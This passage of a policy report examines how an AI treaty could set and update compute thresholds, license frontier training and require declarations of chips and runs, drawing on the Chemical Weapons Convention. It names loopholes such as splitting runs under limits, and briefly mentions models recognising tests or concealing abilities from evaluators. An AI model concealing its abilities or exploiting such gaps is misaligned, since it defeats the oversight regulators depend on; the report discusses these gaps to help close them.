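
| | Progress of 3× a year | Progress of 20× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁴ FLOP; 2 years on 16 H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP; 2 years on 16 H100s |
| After one year | 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP; 8 months | 5 × 10²² FLOP; 5 weeks |
| After two years | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP; under 3 months | 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP; under 2 days |

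An ability that the treaty prohibits anyone from training today could be trained without permission after about 18 months at the faster rate, or just over four years at the slower rate.

The higher estimate needs some caution because it includes gains from later training stages and describes catch-up, meaning how little computing power later developers need to match an ability that someone else has already reached. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested only the first stage, using small models built with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times more efficient. Together, these gains multiply to about 44-fold over six years, slightly less than a doubling each year. A treaty still needs to plan for catch-up, because anyone trying to evade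 a threshold can copy what others have learned.

The pace of progress can also change abruptly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis, examined 13 OpenAI models that the company had tested on the same text. The logarithm of perplexity, an equivalent measure of loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until a break in February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A FLOP threshold captures gains from larger training runs, but gains from better methods make it out of date sooner. The loss figures alone are not enough to determine how much each contributed to the acceleration.

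The forum writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a less alarming explanation. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the break was a single catch-up rather than a lasting change of pace. This is plausible, but even a single catch-up can make a threshold outdated before officials' next annual review.

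A licensing threshold can also become too low, because as computation gets cheaper, a requirement meant for a handful of frontier developers starts to cover ordinary firms. Officials may need to raise the licensing threshold while lowering the ban threshold, so they should be able to change each separately.

### Further training, split runs and gains in use

Developers can improve an existing model without repeating its first stage of training. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported in 2025 that the later stages took 10 to 20% of a model's training computation, up from about 1% when lawmakers first proposed compute thresholds. Scher and colleagues set a limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of older models. For a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, 10 to 20% of the training computation would be one to two times that limit. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the limit is only a thousandth of the original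 computation.

The draft treaty's definition of a training run has no rule for adding up the compute used in successive runs. A developer could carry out ten runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP, each under the limit, and reach a total of nine times the limit. Drafters could close this gap by counting all training on a model and its copies from the day the treaty enters into force. This rule would be hard to apply to open-weight models, since a firm that downloads an altered copy may not know how much training others have already done on it.

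Developers can also split a run across several sites. Ten sites with 16 H100s each could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 73 days, or longer if slow connections delayed the run. The draft treats chips as one cluster if they share a location, if the connections between machines exceed 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". That last condition makes the ten-site run unlawful at any connection speed, though it would be hard to detect. When the sites are in different countries, each government might see only a small run, so each should have to report the total for the whole run.

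Some gains in capability involve no training. OpenAI's o1 and later reasoning models perform better when given more computing time per question, and a developer can set hundreds of small models to work on one task. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws built around pretraining would miss this shift. Caputo also cited evidence that pretraining might be "hitting a wall". The 2026 loss figures contradict this, but such laws would still miss gains made without training.

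A facility threshold covers the hardware for such work but does not limit the work itself, since a declared data centre may lawfully run existing models. Drafters could require a licence for using more than a set number of chips on a single task, but the authority would then need to know what customers were doing. Models that keep learning while in use are easier to cover because the draft counts any process that optimises parameters as training. The operator would therefore have to add that computation to the model's total.

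### Changing the thresholds

The slowest way to change a threshold is a formal amendment, which states usually have to ratify. This protects their consent and gives companies plenty of notice, but it could take years. If progress is 20-fold a year, a two-year delay would make the threshold wrong by a factor of 400.

Parties can amend a technical annex faster than the treaty itself if the annex has a simpler procedure. Under Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a technical change to an annex takes effect without ratification if the executive council recommends it and no party objects within 90 days. If a party objects, the conference of all the parties decides. Even an unopposed change can take about a year, because it enters into force 180 days after its approval. In October 2018, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of nerve agents, and the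 addition took effect in June 2020. Over those 20 months, a FLOP threshold would have become outdated by a factor of six at the slower rate of progress and almost 150 at the faster one.

Scher and colleagues would let the head of the international body change FLOP thresholds, the cluster limit and the boundaries of banned research immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council approves it, and either the United States or China can veto it there. Of the three procedures, this is the only one that could keep up with a sudden advance, but it also requires the least consent from states. A company in Canada could have its planned training run prohibited overnight, without Canada having a vote, and permitted again a month later.

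The draft's emergency clause has no rule for runs already under way. A developer might be halfway through a lawful run of 8 × 10²³ FLOP when the ban threshold dropped to 5 × 10²³. Most legal systems would not allow the state to punish the developer for computation already done, and many would not let a foreign official redefine a crime without a domestic legal act. Drafters could avoid both problems by requiring the national authority to suspend licences when an emergency change is made, which it can do at once under powers parliament has already granted. A developer would commit an offence only by continuing the run after receiving notice.

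Parties could also agree in advance to lower the ban threshold and the cluster limit by a factor of three each year unless they voted to stop. States would consent to the whole schedule when they joined, and companies could plan around it. Parties would still need an emergency power to respond to sudden advances. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, alone cut the computation required by a factor of 7.2.

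A cluster limit cannot keep falling for long. The limit of 16 H100s is already twice the figure that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes as clearly safe, according to a note in the book's web text. If the limit fell by a factor of three each year, it would reach a single H100 in about two and a half years, and after that the duty would begin to cover personal computers.

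## Choosing between common licensing criteria and national discretion

A threshold determines which developers need a licence, but not what they must do to get one. If the treaty leaves those requirements to each state, one state may spend months on an application that another would approve in an afternoon. If the treaty fixes every requirement, states give up a decision they make for themselves in most other industries. The workable positions in between are easier to compare once it is clear what a licence involves.

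### From application to appeal

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 rented H100s. Before the run, it applies to the national authority and describes its training method, data and hardware. Trager, Harack and colleagues propose much the same procedure in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), but would also have the firm or a third party assess the planned system's risks.

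Belfield suggests that the evidence take the form of a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. Operators of nuclear power plants already have to submit one. The evidence will often be inconclusive, so the law needs to assign the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues report that Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence of safety. The same review discusses work by Righetti, who assumes that officials will have to show that a model is dangerous. Righetti therefore wants tests that would convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help.

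The authority then grants the licence, refuses it or grants it with conditions. In the United States, Senate negotiators want the government to be able to block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A deadline for the decision protects the applicant from endless delay. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal for an American agency, would go further by automatically approving some applications that closely resemble existing licences and involve no significant gain in capability. That seems reasonable for a product built on a licensed model, but it would be risky for a training run, because the developer often cannot predict how capable the result will be.

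Licence conditions apply for as long as the licence lasts and could require the developer to keep the model's parameters on isolated machines, test the model each time the computation doubles and report serious incidents within a day. Domestic inspectors would check compliance, and Trager and colleagues want them to have the technical means to confirm that the developer ran the approved project on the approved chips.

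If inspectors suspect a breach, the authority suspends the licence and the training run stops. At $3 an hour for each chip, 100,000 idle H100s would cost about $7 million a day. But developers save copies of a model throughout training, so they can resume later. An authority can therefore reasonably suspend first and investigate afterwards, provided the law lets the order take effect before a hearing.

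Revocation is permanent and should require proof of a serious breach. A developer that loses its licence three-quarters of the way through a training run still has a partly trained model, so the revocation order has to cover moving, copying and using that model.

The developer should be able to appeal to a court, which would hold closed hearings to protect technical secrets. A suspension needs to stay in force during the appeal, since the training run might otherwise finish before the judges rule. To limit the developer's wait, the law could require a ruling within perhaps 30 days.

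### Licences for developers, runs, releases and data centres

A state can license the company, each training run, each release or the data centre. The four licences deal with different risks.

| Licence | What it can require | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Company-wide security, staff vetting, a record of compliance | Whether a particular run is acceptable |
| Training run | Limits on size and method, tests during training, means of stopping | Theft of training methods; later use of the model |
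| Release | Independent tests, safeguards, limits on copying | Use of the model inside the company |
| Data centre | Customer checks, chip records, physical security | What a licensed customer's model can do |

Ball and Ramakrishnan give a good reason for the developer licence. Some risks, such as an employee sabotaging the company's internal safety systems, are not tied to any one model, so a licence for a single training run would address them only indirectly.

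The data-centre licence helps to enforce the others. Under the scheme Trager and colleagues describe, an operator may not supply computing power to an unlicensed firm or project. This works only if the data-centre threshold is low enough relative to the training threshold. ControlAI would require a licence for training above 10²⁵ FLOP and for data centres above 10¹⁷ operations a second, roughly 100 H100s. A site running at that speed would need just over three years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so unlicensed sites would pose little danger. Trager and colleagues give 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 chips as examples. With those figures, an operator with slightly fewer than 1,000 H100s could host a run that reached the training threshold in about 12 days, without needing a licence of its own.

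Release is the last point at which an authority can keep a model from the public. Belfield would let regulators demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training before allowing release. But some of the risk arises earlier, when companies use their models internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI pursue goals their developers did not intend. A release licence should therefore cover a model from its first substantial use inside the company.

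Requiring all four licences would add to the complaint that licensing favours large firms. An authority could limit the burden by accepting one security audit for all four.

### Four degrees of harmonisation

A treaty can require more or less uniformity in how parties license frontier AI development. Each row of the table adds to or tightens the requirements in the row before it.

| Degree of harmonisation | Sample treaty wording |
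|---|---|
| Bare duty to license | "Each Party shall ensure that no person begins a covered training run on its territory without a licence from its national authority." |
| Required topics | "Before deciding on an application, the national authority shall assess the applicant's security, its testing plans and its ability to halt the run." |
| Minimum criteria | "The national authority shall refuse a licence to any applicant that does not meet the criteria in Annex B. A Party may set stricter criteria." |
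| Identical criteria with international approval | "National authorities shall apply the criteria in Annex B and no others. A licence shall take effect only once the international body has approved it." |

Governments give up almost no sovereignty under a treaty that requires them to license frontier AI development but lets each state set its own criteria. Negotiators could agree on such a duty quickly, and a parliament could enact it in a few clauses. But it also encourages forum shopping, in which companies choose the country with the easiest rules. Frontier developers can do this without moving their staff, by renting chips abroad. A state that wanted to attract data centres could comply by selling a licence to every applicant. Even so, the duty would give each party a licensing authority, a list of applicants and a legal power to refuse them, all of which a stricter treaty would need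 later.

A treaty can list the topics an authority must examine but leave it free to approve the run whatever it finds. Many laws on environmental impact assessment work like this. Each application takes longer to process, but negotiators still avoid arguing over how much security is enough. The main benefit is a written record, which would let other parties demand an explanation if an authority approved a run after its own staff had found that the developer could not stop it. Forum shopping would continue, but the records would provide evidence of which governments were lax.

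Minimum criteria oblige a government to refuse some applicants but leave it free to be stricter. This reduces forum shopping, because states can differ only in what they require beyond the minimum and in how well they enforce it. Minimum criteria take much longer to negotiate than national discretion, and they need common definitions. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that American states with similar compute thresholds could reach different results because they count the computation differently. The same could happen between countries.

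In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, an ICT4Peace paper, Stauffacher (2026) argues for a small core of binding rules and cites banking as a precedent. After the 2008 financial crisis, states agreed on shared standards for banks whose collapse would endanger the global system, including extra capital, tighter supervision and plans for winding up a failing bank. The rest of banking stayed under national rules. For AI, Stauffacher would limit the binding core to models above a threshold of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP that have also shown abilities well beyond those of earlier models. Nobody can confirm a model's abilities before its training begins, so the second condition suits a release licence better than a licence to train.

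Identical criteria with international approval would end forum shopping between parties, since the same body would decide wherever the company applied. A government would lose the right to refuse on its own grounds, and every training run would have to wait for a second decision. The criteria might improve faster, because one body would learn from every application. But that body would also see many of the companies' secrets, and Trager and colleagues expect that if an international body examined the most advanced firms, knowledge of their techniques would probably spread.

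Minimum criteria look like the best compromise for a first treaty. Of the four arrangements, they are the loosest that still requires a government to refuse some licenses, and they allow secret information to stay within the country.

### What the minimum criteria could contain

Negotiators have to decide which criteria belong in the treaty itself and which in an annex that parties can change more easily. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) recommends that certification schemes emphasise governance criteria of lasting value and adjust technical criteria as AI changes. A licensing treaty could similarly put the governance criteria in its main text and the technical ones in the annex.

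| Subject | In the treaty text | In the annex |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Protect the model's parameters from theft | The kind of attacker that the protection must withstand |
| Stopping | Be able to halt the run and withdraw access to the model | The time allowed, and how often to rehearse |
| Testing | Test during training and give the authority every result | The tests, and the stages at which to run them |
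| Incidents | Report serious incidents promptly | Which incidents count, and the deadline |
| Responsibility | Name a director who answers for compliance | Nothing |

The annex could matter more than the treaty text. The research organisation RAND defines five levels of security for AI developers, and Belfield noted in 2024 that no company had reached level 3, the level likely to stop criminal gangs and insiders. A treaty that required level 3 at that time would have denied every frontier developer a licence. Negotiators could impose a temporary ban this way, even unintentionally.

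### Recognising another state's licence

Under mutual recognition, each party accepts the others' licences as if it had issued them itself. Aviation has worked this way since the Chicago Convention of 1944. China's civil aviation law, for example, recognises foreign aircraft certificates and crew licences if the rules for issuing them meet international minimum standards.

Mutual recognition of licenses saves companies from repeating the licensing process in several countries. It also makes each authority's mistakes more serious, because if one party licenses a careless developer, every other party has to accept that license. Recognition therefore depends on minimum criteria, and probably on some check that each authority applies them.

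Parties could reduce the risk by recognising each other's evidence but making their own licensing decisions. A security audit carried out in Japan would count in France, but French officials would decide whether the findings were good enough. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment, has a similar rule against testing the same product twice. Stauffacher places mutual recognition of such assessments among the voluntary measures. Voluntary recognition may be enough for evidence, but a company could rely on a foreign licence only if the treaty obliged states to accept it.

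A state also needs a way to withdraw recognition in an emergency. In 2015, a Russian charter flight crashed in the Sinai desert shortly after leaving Sharm el-Sheikh, and Britain stopped all flights to and from that airport without needing to wait for an international ruling. An AI treaty could allow the same but require the state to give reasons within a few days, so that states could not use safety as a pretext for shutting out foreign competitors.

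### Certifying jurisdictions instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify states, which would license companies themselves. Its auditors would check whether each state had put the international standards into law and could reliably enforce them. National regulators would handle license applications, so most technical secrets would stay in the country where the developer works. Other states would enforce certification by restricting trade with uncertified states.

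The proposal draws on the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which audits national aviation authorities and publishes how far each complies with its standards. The American aviation regulator can ban a country's airlines if that country's oversight falls short, even if no airline has done anything wrong. ICAO also helps states improve. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, ICAO staff and experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained people there.

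The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, runs a stricter kind of audit. It examines a state's law and then separately assesses whether the system achieves 11 defined outcomes. It puts states with weak controls on a public grey or black list. An AI audit should also assess results separately, because a state could otherwise pass with a good statute and an authority that had never refused anyone a licence. Cihon and colleagues identify this gap between a certificate and practice as a common failure of certification.

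Supervision would be harder to assess for AI than for aviation. An aviation authority oversees thousands of flights, so poor supervision leaves evidence. A national AI authority might license three frontier training runs in a year, and auditors who visited between runs would find laws, budgets and staff but very little supervision to judge. They could ask to observe a rehearsed suspension, which would at least show whether the authority could stop a run.

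Small states might not be able to afford an authority with the right expertise. Trager and colleagues would let them ask the organisation to monitor companies on their behalf, while keeping the power to punish those companies. Outside monitoring could also make the findings more credible. Hans Blix made a similar point when he headed the International Atomic Energy Agency, saying that an inspection sign in a lift might be less credible if it said the building's owner had done the inspection.

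The scheme has two gaps that a treaty would need to fill. It covers only civilian AI, so a military laboratory could train a frontier model without affecting its country's certificate. It also depends on the organisation being willing to deny certification to powerful states, and one that relied on American and Chinese support would find it very hard to withdraw either country's certificate. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the major powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation or nuclear power. Jurisdictional certification would probably work best for the many states that host data centres or smaller developers, with stronger checks between the United States and China.

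In its favour, the scheme could start soon. Trager and colleagues recommend that states agree on the organisation's structure within six months of a summit and develop the standards separately. They also think the organisation could operate without a treaty giving it special powers.

### One company in three countries

Suppose a company has its headquarters in Canada, rents 50,000 H100s in Norway and employs its engineers in India. All three states are parties to the treaty, and the company needs a licence for its planned training run.

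Under minimum criteria, the treaty has to say which state decides whether to grant a licence. The sample wording covers anyone who "begins" a run on a party's territory. Suppose a Canadian company uses chips in Norway, and an engineer in India types the command that starts the run. The run could be said to begin in either Norway or India. Norway is the better choice for the training licence because its officials can enter the building and cut the power. Canada should license the developer because it can question the directors and fine the company. India would issue no licence, but it would have to forbid people on its territory from working on an unlicensed run and help the other two states investigate.

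If the criteria for a training licence included a valid developer licence, Norway could not allow the run once Canada had refused the company a developer licence. If Canada approved the company but Norway refused the run, the company might try Iceland. Export-control agreements address this with a "no undercut" policy, which stops a buyer from shopping around for a willing exporter. An AI treaty could require each authority to notify the others when it refuses a licence, and forbid them to license the same run until the company had corrected the fault that led to the refusal.

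Conflicts during the run are more urgent. Canada might suspend the developer for hiding an incident while Norway saw no reason to stop. The safest rule is that every party must enforce another's suspension immediately and may dispute it only afterwards. This would sometimes halt a harmless run, at a cost of about $3.6 million a day for the idle chips. If India ordered the engineers to stop work, the run might continue in Norway unsupervised, so the training licence should require the company to keep someone there who can shut it down.

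Under identical criteria with international approval, the company would apply through Norway, which would check the application and forward it to the international body. Canada and India could comment but not decide. If Canada opposed the run and Norway supported it, the body's decision would settle the matter for both. A harder conflict would arise if Norway thought the company failed one of the criteria and the international body thought it passed. The sample wording has no rule for whose view prevails. Drafters should let either Norway or the body refuse the run, because otherwise Norway might have to host one that its own experts considered dangerous.

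If an international body issued the licence, the company would get one licensing decision instead of two, and any order to stop would come from that body. But a mistaken approval would bind all the states involved, whereas under national licensing either Canada or Norway could have prevented the training run. The company would also need somewhere to challenge a refusal, because a Canadian or Norwegian court might have no power over an international body.

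### Licensing without a reliable safety test

All these arrangements require an authority that can tell a good application from a bad one. Critics object that nobody can reliably test whether a frontier model is safe, so the authority would be giving official approval based on a guess.

The evidence for this objection is strong. Small changes in how testers phrase a question can significantly alter a model's score, and testers cannot foresee every way a model might cause harm. Scholefield and colleagues point out that the UK's AI Security Institute has said current evaluations cannot certify that a model is safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) adds that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that their abilities might change suddenly with scale.

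Outside experts have struggled to confirm Anthropic's safety arguments. In February 2026, the company argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's report did not adequately support that claim. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the company's later argument about misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked solely from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication, although it made no redactions.

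A licensing authority could demand more evidence and would not need the company's permission to publish, but greater access does not remove the uncertainty. Anthropic shared extensive private data on how far AI was speeding up its research for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and much of the evidence still had several plausible interpretations. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a licence had required a pause at that threshold, Anthropic and the authority could have disagreed in good faith about whether the company had to pause.

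Scher and colleagues conclude that states should ban frontier training instead of licensing it. They argue that nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. They also consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. On that view, an official who was 90% sure that a training run was safe should still refuse it. They would lift the ban only under conditions such as a multi-year record of solving alignment problems.

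The objection succeeds against any licence that declares a model safe, but is weaker against one that covers only the developer's conduct. Without predicting the model's behaviour, inspectors can check whether its parameters are on isolated machines, whether incident reports match the logs and whether engineers can halt a run in the permitted time. These conditions would also be useful if the safety tests turned out to be wrong, because the model would be harder to steal and officials could stop a run once they learned of a problem.

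Such a licence still leaves a serious risk. The power to stop a run helps only if someone notices a reason to use it, and they might not if the model concealed its abilities. A developer could also meet every security and reporting condition while its models became steadily more dangerous. These problems are a good argument for combining licences with a ban above some level. Scher and colleagues also combine the two, allowing approved runs below their ban threshold, and differ from supporters of licensing mainly over where the ban should begin.

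Where licensing applies, outcomes could depend more on who bears the burden of proof than on the criteria. On present evidence, an authority would refuse every frontier application if developers had to prove their models safe, and approve nearly all of them if officials had to prove danger. Unless the treaty settles the burden of proof, each state can choose whether licensing is a ban or a formality while applying the same criteria.

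## Declaring training runs and compute facilities

Only the national authority learns about a training run from a licence application. Other parties depend on the state's declaration, which must reach the international body early enough for someone to act on it.

A treaty needs four kinds of declaration. An initial inventory lists the chips a state has when it joins, and periodic updates keep that list current. Advance notice of a training run describes what a developer plans to train. An amendment corrects an earlier declaration when the plan or the hardware changes.

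| Declaration | Company to national authority | National authority to international body |
|---|---|---|
| Initial inventory | 60 days after the treaty enters into force | 120 days after entry into force |
| Periodic update | 14 days before the state's update is due | Every 90 days |
| Advance notice of a run | 30 days before the start | 14 days before the start |
| Notice of a change | 5 days before a planned change; 1 day after an unplanned one | 2 days before a planned change; 2 days after an unplanned one |

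The 120-day and 90-day periods come from the draft by Scher and colleagues, and the other periods are illustrative. The data-centre operator would file the inventory and its updates, because it knows which chips are in the building, and the developer would file the notice of a run. Both would report to the authority of the state where the chips are, even if the developer is foreign. That authority would have 16 days to compare a notice with the licence and the inventory before passing it on. The international body could then take a week to ask questions, and the state could take five days to answer, which would leave two days before the run begins.

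### The chemical industry's declarations

Article VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention, as published by the OPCW, lets each party make and use toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes. In return, the party must declare the relevant plants within 30 days of the convention entering into force for it and every year after that, and must open them to verification. The convention sorts the most sensitive chemicals into three schedules, broadly according to how useful they are for weapons and how much industry needs them. A looser category covers large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals.

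| Category | Example | When a state must declare a site | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | Almost any production; research and medical laboratories making under 100 g a year are exempt | Quantities, stocks, purposes and production methods |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | Above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | Quantities, purposes and export destinations |
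| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | Above 30 tonnes a year | A range, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes, and purposes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many industrial products | Above 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | The site, its main activities and a range |

A state declares Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 sites twice for each year. At least 60 days before the year begins, it reports what the companies expect to do, and within 90 days of the year's end it reports what they did. If a company later adds an activity to its plans, the state must declare the addition at least five days before the activity starts. A state must give 180 days' notice of a new Schedule 1 facility or a change to an existing one. States also report national totals for Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals, including how much they traded with each country.

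The Chemical Weapons Convention leaves a company's deadline for declaring to national law. In Britain, a site that expects to make more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in the coming year files an electronic form with the national authority, according to the UK government's guidance, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). According to the OPCW (2026), states must send it confidential declarations with an official representative or through a secure online system, and 42 of the 72 declarations for 2025 that it had received by 21 April 2026 came through that system.

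Some declarations contain errors that leave the OPCW unable to tell whether a site qualifies for inspection. Under the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022), the state has 90 days to respond. Staff send a reminder after 60 days and inform the executive council if the state still does not respond.

### What carries over to compute

Asking for more detail about more dangerous activities carries over well to AI. A treaty could require a full account of training runs close to the ban threshold, but only a capacity range for data centres that run existing models. The rule that a Schedule 2 site must stay in the declarations if it exceeded the limit in any of the previous three years is also worth copying. Without such a rule for chips, an operator with 20 H100s could remove five before each update and avoid a register that covers only holdings above 16.

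Yearly declarations would be far too slow for training runs. A cluster of 100,000 H100s can finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 12 days, so an annual report would often describe a model that was already on sale. If a state took the full 90 days to answer a question, the same cluster could perform about 7.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time.

Inspectors can also check whether quantities of a chemical add up, because a tonne of thiodiglycol that enters a plant has to leave it, stay in a tank or become something else. Training, by contrast, uses electricity and time and leaves behind logs and a file that anyone with access can copy. The best equivalent of a chemical stock is the chips, which are easier to track in one respect because each can have its own serial number.

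The treaty needs separate declarations for facilities and for training runs. Equipment limits what a chemical plant can make, but a data centre can switch from answering customers' questions to training a new model without any visible change to the building.

### MIRI's register and advance reports

Under Article V of the draft by Scher and colleagues, each party has 120 days to send the international body a register of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. The register lists the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. The party must send an updated register at least every 90 days. Broken and surplus chips stay on the register until the international body has certified their destruction. The number of chips on the last register, plus arrivals, minus departures and certified destructions, should therefore always equal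 the number now on site.

The 120-day deadline is four times as long as the CWC's 30 days, but governments have more to do, since they must also find the clusters and move some of them into declared facilities. In those 120 days, 100,000 undeclared H100s could perform about 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the draft's ban threshold. Scher and colleagues discuss a staged alternative, in which states would declare sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. They worry that stages would give states more opportunities to hide chips. But if the last stage still ended on day 120, no state would gain any time, and the most powerful sites would be on the register months earlier.

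Parties must also give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, within a country or across a border. The international body must approve each move, and its inspectors may watch. The draft makes an exception for emergencies but sets no minimum number of chips, so a data centre would have to wait two weeks to send a single faulty chip away for repair. Large clusters replace chips constantly, so drafters could let operators declare routine replacements in batches.

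The party must report its code, data and estimated FLOP before a run above the oversight threshold, but the draft doesn't specify how many days before. A late report would mostly delay the developer's own run, which cannot start until both inspectors have approved it. The code and data can stay at the training site, where the international body's staff would review them under supervision. The body also approves a set of small modifications in advance, and the party reports any that the developer makes. The draft has no procedure for larger changes, which would presumably need a new report.

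In the earlier version, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the agency can extend the 30-day limit as often as it likes by giving notice. A party can only appeal against excessive delay.

### A minimal declaration

A much shorter declaration would give only the location, capacity, operator and planned compute. Almost any national authority could collect these facts. They would be useful for calculating how quickly the site could reach a prohibited size, but would not reveal whether a developer had split one large run into several small ones or was using a banned training method.

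Under MIRI's version, the international body can answer both questions, but only if it has enough specialists to read the code. Governments may refuse this version simply because it brings outsiders close to a company's most valuable secrets. Belfield suggests a middle option for the largest data centres, in which auditors would receive anonymised reports on how much the chips were being used. One technique he cites would show whether a chip was busy without revealing what it was computing.

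The four facts are probably enough for a site that only runs existing models. For a training run, a declaration should add the dates, the specific chips used and the model's training history. These additions reveal little about a company's methods and make it much harder to disguise a large run as a small one.

### A specimen declaration

If a Canadian company rents 500 H100s from a data-centre operator in Norway to train a translation model, Norway sends the declaration because the chips are there.

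| Field | Entry | What a checker can test |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | NO-2027-014 | Whether later notices concern the same run |
| Site | Halden Compute, Hall B; facility NO-F-03 | Whether the site is on the register and has enough power |
| Site operator | Halden Compute; licence NO-C-008 | Whether its customer records show the same rental |
| Developer | Tamarack Speech, Canada; licence CA-D-021 | Whether Canada confirms that the licence is valid |
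| Chips | 500 H100s; serial numbers in a separate list | Whether the chips are on site, and whether another run claims them |
| Dates | 1 to 15 March 2027 | Whether activity starts early or continues too long |
| Planned compute | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | Whether the chips could do this much, or far more, in 14 days |
| Counting method | 8-bit operations, each counted once; restarts included | Whether the total follows the treaty's rules |
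| Starting model | None; all parameters new | Whether earlier training should count towards the total |
| Purpose and method | Speech translation; standard pretraining | Whether the finished model and the code fit the description |
| Other work on these chips | None during the run | Whether all the declared uses account for the chips' activity |
| Code and data | Kept on site; digital fingerprint in a separate file | Whether anyone has replaced the files since the declaration |
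| Person able to stop the run | Duty manager, with a telephone number | Whether the manager answers and can halt the chips |

A digital fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. If the developer later alters or replaces the file, its fingerprint will no longer match the original, so an inspector can detect the change even though the file never left the building.

Officials can check some of these entries against each other without visiting Norway. At the speed used earlier for 8-bit training, 500 H100s running for 14 days perform 500 × 14 × 8.55 × 10¹⁹, or about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which matches the plan. The same chips would need a little over 23 days to reach the ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. If they were still training on 25 March, either they had run more slowly than declared or the run had passed the threshold.

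*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking that declared computing is what the state claims from checking that there is no undeclared computing. Most fields in the specimen help with the first task. The list of chips and the entry for other work also help with the second, because inspectors can add up the declared uses at a site and look for unexplained activity. No field can reveal a data centre that the state has left off the register.

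If Tamarack decided in the second week to add 200 chips, Norway would send a notice under the same reference number. Under the OPCW's handbook, a state makes such corrections by replacing the whole page, preferably with the changes underlined.

### Late, inconsistent and missing declarations

Late declarations are routine under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). Of the 90 states with activities to declare that had reported on 2024 by 31 March 2026, 21 had missed the 31 March 2025 deadline, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). Kuwait filed almost a year late, but most delays are shorter. The OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025) counted 14 late states by the end of May 2025, ten of which had filed within 30 days of the deadline.

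Declaring an annual total for an industrial chemical a month late does little harm, but a training run could start and finish within that month. Drafters could bar developers from starting a run until the international body had acknowledged the declaration. A late declaration would then delay the developer's run, giving the developer good reason to press its government to hurry.

The Chemical Weapons Convention doesn't require a state to report that it has nothing to declare, although some do so voluntarily. In 2025, OPCW staff had to contact eight states that had declared activities for 2023 but sent nothing for 2024, to ask whether they still had anything to declare. An AI treaty should require states to report that they have nothing to declare, because a state with no covered clusters would otherwise look the same as one that had ignored the deadline.

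Inconsistent counting is even more common than lateness. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* reports that states declared 817 transfers of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals above the reporting thresholds for 2019, and that 581 of them (71%), involving 92 states, showed discrepancies. With so many mismatches, a real diversion of chemicals could easily be mistaken for a clerical error. The parties have adopted guidance to make import and export figures more consistent, according to the WTO's account of the convention.

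The OPCW's handbook reduces such confusion with worked examples. In one, a plant that consumes 12 tonnes of a 65% solution declares 7.80 tonnes of the chemical. States would need similar examples for counting FLOP. If Norway counted each 8-bit operation once and Canada counted two of them as one 16-bit operation, Norway would declare the Tamarack run as 6 × 10²³ FLOP and Canada would declare it as 3 × 10²³.

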